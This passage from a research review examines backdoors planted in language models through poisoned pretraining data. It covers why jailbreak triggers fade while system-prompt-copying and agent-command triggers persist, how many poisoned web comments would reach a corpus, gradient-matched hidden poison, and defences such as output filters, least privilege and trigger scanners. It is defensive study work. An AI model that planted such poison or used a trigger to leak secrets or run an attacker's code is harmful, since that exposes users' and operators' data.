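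Other results in the same paper are harder to explain by opposing training data. The researchers retrained a public 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor and tested it on 88 harmful requests about code and cybersecurity. The backdoor's success rate fell from 93.2% to 92.0%, a difference of one request. For a Llama 2 model poisoned through human feedback, the rate rose from 26.9% to 28.8%. The paper's own jailbreak backdoor also survives moderate retraining on refusals. Opposing data can therefore remove a jailbreak backdoor, but does not always do so.

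Training can also remove a backdoor without examples that directly oppose it. Training on 100,000 ordinary instructions removed the compliance backdoor from Llama 3.1, although none of them contained a harmful request. The work on gradient compatibility shows that clean training can raise a backdoor's loss through the weights they share. Training on news, which contained no lesson about system prompts, also cut the success rate of the copying backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* by more than half. The lack of examples against copying is therefore probably not the only reason it survived in OLMo.

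### How deep refusal training goes

Safety training may also counteract a jailbreak in only part of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) summarises research on "shallow" safety alignment, which found that an aligned model's probabilities differ from its base model's almost exclusively over the first few output tokens. An ordinary refusal opens with an apology, and a reply that starts differently may continue much as it would have before safety training.

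Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation based on which tokens get the largest training updates. With a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 1 − p. If a base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the first word after a harmful request, training on a refusal pushes that word's score up with a strength of 0.98. Once the apology has begun, the model can already predict the rest of the refusal fairly well. A later token with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of only 0.1, so most of the learning happens at the beginning.

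They prove that the updates at late positions become small as the base model's confidence approaches certainty. Their measurements show a milder effect, since a probability of 0.5 still leaves a push of 0.5. They call this a soft version of their assumption and note that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible.

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reviews work by Huang and others, who traced safety alignment in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and by Chen and others, who found that about 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect. Kazemi and others bypassed the safeguards through a single neuron. A backdoor added to a finished assistant may therefore need to change very little, which would help explain why fine-tuning attacks work with so few examples. A web attacker's poison can't target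 this part of the network because the model sees the poison before refusal training gives that part its role.

Not all the evidence suggests that the training is this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much alignment suppresses each token of an unsafe reply, using

suppression at token t = log p(token t | unaligned model) − log p(token t | aligned model)

This quantity resembles the trigger's gain but compares two models instead of two inputs. Between tokens 20 and 100, it averaged 3.3 under the paper's baseline training and 9.0 under a staged curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, even the baseline made each unsafe token about 27 times less probable on average, well past the opening. Over 50 tokens, that would subtract 165 nats, far more than the 5 nats that the jailbreak trigger added in the invented example. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports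 that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grow stronger as a harmful reply goes on, although the model may not act on them.

If OLMo's refusal training was shallow, mainly overwriting the opening of a harmful answer the model knew how to give, a reply to the jailbreak trigger should start with a refusal, and any reply that got past that point should be coherent. Neither of the two published replies fits this well, since one starts by agreeing, the other starts with a disclaimer, and both then become incoherent. Two samples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the problem lay in the later tokens, where refusal training should have had the least effect.

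### Capability: an existing skill or a new one

That pattern fits the explanation Zhang and colleagues now prefer, that the models could not learn to write coherent harmful answers at this dose and scale. Copying is easier because the model can already do it and needs only a signal to start.

Part of how language models copy text is well known. Attention heads are components that let a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. If the prompt is "Name three birds that live near the rivers of Scotland" and the reply so far is "Name three", an induction head can match "three" with its earlier occurrence and make "birds" more likely. It can then match "birds" and make "that" more likely. Induction heads form early in training, even in small models, because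 ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases.

This affects the contrast calculation. The figure of 0.05 for every token of an untriggered copy is unrealistic, because a model that has already written several words of the prompt will probably expect the next one. Suppose instead that the trigger raises the first three tokens from 0.01 to 0.95 and the other 47 from 0.80 to 0.98. The gain is then

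3 × log(0.95 / 0.01) + 47 × log(0.98 / 0.80) ≈ 13.7 + 9.5 ≈ 23 nats

This is much less than 147, and more than half of it comes from the first three tokens. The trigger mainly starts the copying, and the induction heads do most of the remaining copying. A smaller gain doesn't necessarily make the backdoor harder to learn, since the model also has less to learn.

The length-triggered backdoor supports this account, because the model copied new system prompts exactly even though the poison contained only ten. Ten prompts could hardly have taught a general copying skill, so the poison more likely connected a new trigger to an existing one. None of these experiments traced the copying to particular heads, so the role of induction heads is an inference. Researchers could test it by disabling those heads in a poisoned model and measuring how much of the system prompt still leaks when the trigger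 is present.

More capable models, such as the Llama models tested by Souly and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, do comply when an attacker poisons their fine-tuning data. They could already write the content and only had to learn when to produce it. But they had also learned to refuse before the poisoning, so the trigger also had high contrast, and the results cannot show which factor mattered more.

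The agent experiment is again the main difficulty for an explanation based on capability. Reproducing one fixed command takes almost no skill, and the declaration-poisoned models did it often. The demonstration-poisoned models had the same architecture and general training but mostly failed, so something other than a lack of skill must have stopped them. Capability also does not protect a backdoor against later training, since Pythia could evidently write German and still stopped doing so.

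Hu and colleagues left open whether backdoors with payloads other than fixed strings can last. The copying backdoor shows that at least some can, since its reply is different for every prompt. Persistence may depend more on whether the model can produce the reply by a simple rule than on whether the reply is always the same. Harmful answers follow no simple rule like copying.

### Measurement: two different tests

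The best-of-ten score for copying favored the attacker more than the unsafe rate for the jailbreak did. A simple calculation shows that this could account for some of the gap between the two results, though Zhang and colleagues do not suggest this explanation.

Suppose that both triggers work on 10% of replies, independently of each other and of the prompt. With ten samples per prompt, the copying trigger would produce a full copy at least once for

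1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of prompts. For the jailbreak, suppose that a clean model gives an unsafe reply 20% of the time. The trigger would turn a tenth of the other 80% into unsafe replies, raising the rate to 28%. With 100 replies from each model, an 8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The first result would look like a serious vulnerability and the second like nothing at all.

The comparison, however, set a higher bar for the context extraction attack, which had to beat a handcrafted attack and not just the same trigger on clean models. A strong jailbreak backdoor would still have shown up without a best-of-ten score, as the gibberish backdoor did. The incoherent replies to the jailbreak trigger are a further sign that the context extraction and jailbreak backdoors behaved differently.

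The brand preferences may seem persistent partly because they were measured with a more sensitive test. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a prepared reply favouring the attacker's choice or to one favouring the alternative. This test can detect a small change in preference that would rarely show in generated text. They could have tested the jailbreak in a similar way by comparing the probabilities of a refusal and a compliant answer, with and without the trigger.

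Differences in measurement cannot explain the very large gap between the two kinds of poison in the agent experiment, because Hu and colleagues scored both with the same requests, number of samples and payload.

### Poison form: demonstrations and declarations

Hu and colleagues' distinction between response patterns and beliefs cannot directly explain the OLMo results, because the copying and jailbreak poisons were both demonstrations in the same five chat templates.

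Form could still matter in combination with the payload. Every copying demonstration shows the complete rule, since the reply is the user's message and nothing else in the document could account for it. A jailbreak demonstration is more ambiguous, because a model could predict the harmful answer from the request alone and ignore the trigger. The same document is compatible with "answer this kind of question", "answer when the trigger is present" and "write in this rambling style". Learning any one of these would reduce the model's loss, and the model may not learn the one the attacker wanted.

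The agent demonstrations are less ambiguous than this, because the payload was a strange reply to the user's request. By this reasoning they should have worked well, but they did not. Transfer between formats may have been a greater problem for them, since Hu and colleagues wrapped them in 32 chat templates, none of which was the agent's own. But the OLMo copying poison used only five templates and had to transfer in the same way, so unfamiliar templates alone do not stop demonstration poison from working.

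Document length may be a simpler part of the explanation. At equal token counts, the copying poison probably had about six times as many documents as the jailbreak poison, so the model would have seen the trigger about six times as often. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. But the jailbreak poison still had half a million documents, and the gibberish backdoor persisted with a hundredth of the tokens. A shortage of examples could explain the jailbreak result only if the task needed far more of them than gibberish did, and that would again make capability part of the explanation.

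### Telling the explanations apart

The evidence favours a combination of explanations. Capability best explains why the triggered replies were incoherent, and contrast helps explain why the model had so little to learn about the trigger. Opposition then made whatever the model had learned less likely to produce harmful compliance. The scoring may also have hidden a small remaining effect.

If a pretrained model already tends to comply with harmful requests, a jailbreak trigger planted in pretraining adds little at that stage. Triggered and untriggered replies can differ only after safety training has taught the model to refuse, and that same training discourages the compliance the trigger is meant to produce. Context extraction avoids this problem because copying the prompt is unusual before post-training, and developers have little reason to train against it afterwards.

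Researchers could separate three of the explanations with the checkpoints that Zhang and colleagues planned to release. They would take coherent harmful answers that did not appear in the poison and measure how probable each checkpoint makes them, without generating any text. The explanations predict different patterns:

| Main obstacle | Pretrained model, no trigger | Pretrained model, trigger | After SFT and DPO, trigger |
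|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | Fairly probable | About the same | Improbable |
| Lack of capability | Improbable | Improbable | Improbable |
| Opposition from safety training | Less probable than with the trigger | Clearly more probable | Improbable |

Clean models of the same size would supply the baseline, and a fully trained model would show how probable such answers are for a model that can write them. Measuring each token separately would show whether the gain is limited to the first few, which would mean that the model had learned to produce the opening words of agreement but not the answer that should follow.

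A new pretraining run could use harmless payloads that vary in difficulty and in how common they are without the trigger. For example, repeating a question and answering it in correct rhyming verse are both unusual, but the verse is harder. If the model learned both equally well, its capability would matter less than the payload's contrast with normal behavior. Researchers could then train half of the finished models against each payload to measure the effect of that training. Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten experiments into a single pretraining run with negligible interference, so this comparison might not need a separate run for each payload.

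## What an attacker could do to a deployed assistant

In the pretraining experiments described so far, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. An attacker on the web would first have to get it collected by a crawler and through several filters, then find a use for the trigger once a company had deployed the model. An ordinary extraction prompt is usually a quicker and easier way to read one company's system prompt. A trigger is more dangerous when the assistant holds other people's data, reads text written by strangers and can send messages or run commands.

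### How much text is 0.1%?

Meta pretrained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. To poison 0.1% of a corpus that size, the rate used in the OLMo and agent experiments, an attacker would need

15 trillion × 0.001 = 15 billion tokens

That is 75 million documents as long as those in the agent experiment, or 500 million copying chats like the one about the countries of Europe.

Zhang and colleagues base their claim that poisoning 0.1% of pretraining data is practical on Wikipedia, which they estimate makes up 4.3% of OLMo's data. That estimate looks too high. A full OLMo run uses about 2 trillion tokens, so Wikipedia would have to supply 86 billion, but English Wikipedia has only about 5 billion words. Developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia in their data, but reaching 4.3% would take about a dozen repetitions.

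Wikipedia's share is much smaller in newer corpora. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. Editing 6.5% of those, as Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker could, would poison 0.0044% of all documents. That is less than a twentieth of 0.1%, although a share of documents is not the same as a share of tokens. An attacker could still poison enough Wikipedia pages if the attack needs a fixed number of documents, as in the gibberish experiments, but not if it needs 0.1% of a very large corpus.

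### From a comment to the corpus

An attacker can also post text on websites that belong to other people. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment under an article or blog post would end up in a corpus built like Dolma 3. They multiplied three rates:

0.034 (page has comments) × 0.719 (comment survives text extraction) × 0.055 (page passes the filters) ≈ 0.13%

The first rate comes from 181,857 pages in a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of the text in open corpora. For the second, the researchers replaced comments in saved pages with poison averaging 37.5 words, then ran the tool that converts web pages to plain text. For the third, they applied Dolma 3's filters in order. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained.

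The total of 0.13% includes pages without a comment section, which an attacker would simply skip. Where a page does take comments, 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, of the poisoned comments would reach the corpus. The number of comments an attacker would have to post then depends on how many poisoned pages the attack needs:

| Poisoned pages needed | Where the number comes from | Comments to post |
|---|---|---|
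| 250 | Gibberish backdoor, measured before post-training | 6,300 |
| 2,500 | Agent backdoor with a barely measurable effect | 63,000 |
| 500,000 | Main agent experiment | 12.6 million |
| 300 million | 0.1% of 15 trillion tokens, at 50 tokens per comment | 7.6 billion |

A spammer could manage the first two rows but not the last. The middle rows overstate what an attacker could do, because the documents in the agent experiment were about four times as long as these comments. Moderators would also delete some of the comments. Graf and colleagues separately found that only 23% of pages with comments let visitors post without an account.

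The filters assess whole pages, so one comment should have little effect on the result. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned ones. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds to get more of them through, but survival did not improve significantly. Adverts were useless to the attacker. Browsers load them separately, so the researchers found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots in saved pages.

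Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters; they did not train models on copying or jailbreak poison. At a rate of 0.1%, the poison added about 19 percentage points, at every model size, to the share of comparisons in which the model preferred the attacker's brand. After SFT, the effect was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. But copying and the agent's command worked better in larger models, so the effect of size seems to depend on the payload.

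### What the filters catch

A toxicity filter may catch jailbreak poison, but copying poison contains nothing toxic to detect. A page containing only copying poison might fail the length and repetition rules, but the same text in a comment under a long article would barely change the page's scores.

Another common step has nearly the opposite effect. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before pretraining. Graf and colleagues tested this on about 300 poisoned documents of each kind:

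| Poison | What had to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The repeated text after the trigger | 1.0% |
| Jailbreak | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Jailbreak | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Brand preference | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting destroys copying poison because a model prompted for good prose cuts the pointless repetition. It leaves most of the harmful content in jailbreak poison but usually drops the trigger, so the attacker loses the backdoor. The researchers did not test poison that states its rule in prose. It might survive as well as the brand claims did, though a rewriter could still leave out a meaningless string. Rewriting offers no protection if the developer also trains on the original pages.

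Ordinary quality filters offer much less protection. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran Rando and Tramèr's poisoned jailbreak examples and their clean originals through reproductions of three public filtering pipelines. The survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned text survived more often. These pipelines mainly filter for how well written a page looks, which is a poor indicator of whether someone planted it.

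A mediocre filter may weaken a backdoor a great deal. When Hu and colleagues used a tenth of the poison with the rare-string trigger, as if a filter had caught 90%, the largest model's Pass@32 fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. But single runs varied too much for a developer to count on this, and the researchers still argue that a filter would need to catch nearly all of the poison, because so little is enough to create a backdoor.

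### Poison that hides the payload

A developer who suspected a particular backdoor could search the corpus for its trigger and response. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a response without putting it and its trigger together in the data. Their aim was defensive, to let a dataset's owner use the hidden response to check whether someone had trained a model on the dataset without permission.

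They chose a secret prompt of random tokens and a short random response. Using a model that they had already trained, they computed the gradient that would make the response more likely after the prompt. They then searched for other text whose gradient pointed in a similar direction, by maximising

cos(gradient for the secret, gradient for the poison)

Training on that text should push the model towards the secret response, even though the full secret never appears in the corpus. This method worked in new models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

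Bouaziz and colleagues used a lenient measure of success, checking whether each correct token was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. A clean model would pass for a random token only 0.04% of the time, so the test can prove that someone used the data. But an attacker needs the model to write the payload, and a token can rank in the top 20 without being generated.

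This kind of poison is harder to find with an exact search but is currently easy to filter in other ways. It reads as gibberish, and a public quality classifier marked every sample as low quality. In the one poison sample that Bouaziz and colleagues print, the last words of the secret sequence also appear several times, so a search for fragments would have found them. The method requires the target model's tokenizer, which the web attacker in the OLMo experiment did not know, and they did not test whether the secret survives post-training. Their payload was a fixed response of at most ten tokens. Copying a new context or answering a new harmful request is a different problem, because there is no single response to aim for.

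### What users gain by typing the trigger

A user who types a copying trigger sees the context of their own conversation. They wrote part of it, so they gain only what the operator hid from them, such as the system prompt and perhaps some retrieved documents. *PSM* (2025), a paper on protecting prompts, notes that commercial applications give people an economic incentive to extract system prompts. But some system prompts are public, such as those Anthropic publishes for its Claude chat apps.

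Ordinary extraction prompts remain a strong alternative to poisoning. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an attacker that adapted its prompts to the replies extracted the full secrets from Gemini and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds. Such an attacker can start immediately and choose a target, whereas a poisoner has to wait for a developer to crawl the poison, train a model and release it, and can't know until then whether the attack worked.

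Waiting for a poisoned model to be deployed could be worthwhile for an attacker who wants many companies' system prompts, since one trigger may work on every product built on the model, but not for one who wants a single company's prompt.

The jailbreak trigger makes the assistant answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Here too the attacker has alternatives, such as ordinary jailbreak prompts or an open model fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The trigger is therefore useful only to the extent that the deployed assistant gives better answers than these alternatives. The advantage could be large if the assistant is far more capable than any open model and resists ordinary jailbreaks. But no experiment has yet produced a working jailbreak backdoor from pretraining poison alone.

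### Reaching other people's data

To steal someone else's data, the attacker needs to get the trigger into content that the assistant reads on that person's behalf, and needs a channel to get the data out.

If an attacker emails the copying trigger to an assistant that manages a customer's mailbox, the assistant might respond by showing the customer a copy of their own messages. This would annoy the customer but give the attacker nothing. If the assistant answers emails automatically, however, its reply could carry the copied text to the attacker. A tool that sends messages or opens web addresses could also carry the text, but the model would have to put the copy into the tool call, and the copying poison taught it only to put the copy in its reply.

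Leaking an agent's context is more serious than leaking a system prompt because the context may contain access keys, private files or customer records. A long, random key can still be copied, as the length-triggered backdoor showed.

With the backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues, the attacker doesn't need a separate way to get data out, because the payload is a command that runs the attacker's code, which could find data and send it. The largest model produced the command in an average of 1.8% of replies. At that rate, an attacker who got the rare string in front of 1,000 similar agents, each replying once, would expect about 18 to produce the command.

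Anyone who can place a trigger in an email could also write an instruction there, such as a request to forward the mailbox. This attack, called prompt injection, requires no poisoned training data. A planted trigger has an advantage only if the assistant reliably ignores such instructions or its filters reliably block them. A jailbreak trigger might also get the assistant to follow an injected instruction that it would otherwise refuse, but none of the pretraining experiments tested this combination.

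### Protecting the context

The most dependable defence against context extraction is to leave secrets out of the context. A system prompt doesn't need to contain a database password if ordinary software can log in and return only the records the current user may see. An attacker who uses the trigger can then extract the operator's wording but not the password. This defence doesn't work for information the assistant needs in order to answer, such as the customer's messages.

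If a secret has to stay in the prompt, the operator can scan the assistant's output for it. Of the defences tested in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, only a fixed program that checked each reply for the secret prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. The paper also promotes a vendor's testing product, so independent confirmation would be useful. The result seems to conflict with the 2023 finding that a model could get a prompt past a filter by disguising it. Whether a filter works probably depends on the secret, the filter's design and the disguises the attacker tries.

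Such a filter should catch the copying backdoor's verbatim output, but the operator has to supply the text to look for. That can be a password or the system prompt. Retrieved documents are harder to protect this way, because quoting from them may be the assistant's job. The filter has to check tool calls as well as replies, or an agent could send the secret out in a tool call.

Input filters that check for extraction attempts can miss a poisoned model's trigger. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which checks users' messages for such attempts but does not check the model's replies. A harmless question followed by a meaningless trigger string contains no extraction attempt, so AdvGuard would probably let it through unless it had learned to treat strange strings as suspicious.

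Other defences change the prompt itself. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes operators telling the model never to reveal its instructions, and researchers adding decoy prompts or long runs of meaningless text. *PSM* uses a language model to search for protective wording that leaves the assistant's normal behaviour intact. These defences are all meant to change how the model responds to a request for its prompt, but a backdoored model might copy the protective wording along with the rest of the prompt.

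Replacing the system prompt with a representation that people can't read looks more promising, because a copy would contain no readable instructions. But the operator would need a model that accepts such input. None of these defences has a published test against a backdoor planted during pretraining that makes the model copy its prompt.

### Stopping harmful answers and actions

The jailbreak is easier for input classifiers to detect, because the harmful request still appears before the trigger. A separate classifier that reads the assistant's reply doesn't need to recognise the trigger either. The backdoor should not affect these classifiers unless the developer built them from the same poisoned model, in which case the trigger might disable them too. As with any jailbreak, an attacker could still disguise the request or ask for an encoded answer.

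Nobody has measured how well classifiers stop a pretraining jailbreak, because there is no working one to test. The closest results are about removing backdoors. Clean preference training nearly eliminated some compliance backdoors planted after pretraining, but not others.

For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking actions before they run. A developer can isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, allow only listed commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones or have a classifier screen them. The developer can also apply least privilege, giving the agent only the access its task requires. An agent that can't read a company's credentials can't send them to anyone, even when triggered. Hu and colleagues did not test these measures. Human confirmation may be the weakest, because the planted command resembles ordinary installation commands and a busy user might approve it.

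### Finding a hidden trigger

Several methods try to find the backdoor itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports two of the results in the table, one for Microsoft's scanner and one for probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations). The table also includes results from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen triggered input a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

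| Method | What it looks for | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* | Memorised poison and repeated strings | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms in 13 clean ones | Less reliable when the payload varies |
| Reading the weights | A token from the trigger, without running the model | Found one in 14 of 14 backdoors | 0 of 16 when the attacker trained the model to evade it |
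| Probes | Activations that precede the planted behaviour | AUROC above 99% | May fail on other models or on a backdoor trained to evade them |
| Functional attribution | Inputs that the model handles abnormally | Near-perfect on simple and complex triggers | Tested on backdoors planted by fine-tuning |

The scanner's result applies to payloads that are always the same, but when a model copies its system prompt or complies with a harmful request, its output varies with the prompt. On a more variable task, writing insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of six models. It raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, but that is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 20%, which would be a nuisance for a developer checking many models.

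The weight-reading method failed when the attacker froze some of the model's layers during training. Someone who can only post text online can't do that, so the failure is less relevant to web poisoning than it seems. But the successful detections were on small models that the researchers had backdoored by fine-tuning, and a trigger learned among trillions of other tokens may be harder to detect.

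A few released models do contain a known trigger from pretraining. The developers of Gaperon, a family of open models, planted a harmless one themselves, a Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that process it in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared the ten most important heads for the trigger with the ten most important for the language of the output, using

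overlap = heads in both lists / heads in either list

The overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. The trigger thus relies partly on the model's ordinary language ability. If a copying trigger relies on induction heads in the same way, removing those heads would damage the model's ability to quote or repeat a name.

The signal can also be hard to detect inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon, language probes still classified the triggered text as English through most of the later layers. A developer who monitored those layers for French would have noticed the switch very late.

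### Evidence from real crawls and released models

None of the studies discussed here reports that text from the web planted either backdoor in a deployed assistant, but they do document some of the earlier steps. Opponents of AI run services that feed junk to crawlers. Nepenthes traps crawlers in endless generated pages, and Poison Fountain serves them text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026. They also scanned more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, the corpus used in the agent experiment, and found one Nepenthes page.

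So unwanted text does get from a hostile website into a public training corpus, though rarely. These services do not try to plant a trigger, and the researchers did not train a model on the services' output. Gaperon's trigger did survive into released models, but its developers could put as much poison into the data as they liked.

An attacker who could tamper with post-training would not need to plant poisoned text on the web. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's code.

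The lack of a documented case is weak reassurance, because a backdoor is meant to stay hidden and few companies let outsiders search their training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several poisoning rates, and measure what remains at the end of training. To test system-prompt leakage, a developer could use a trigger that makes the assistant repeat a dummy system prompt. This would test the attack at full scale, with the developer's real filters and post-training, without exposing anything confidential.
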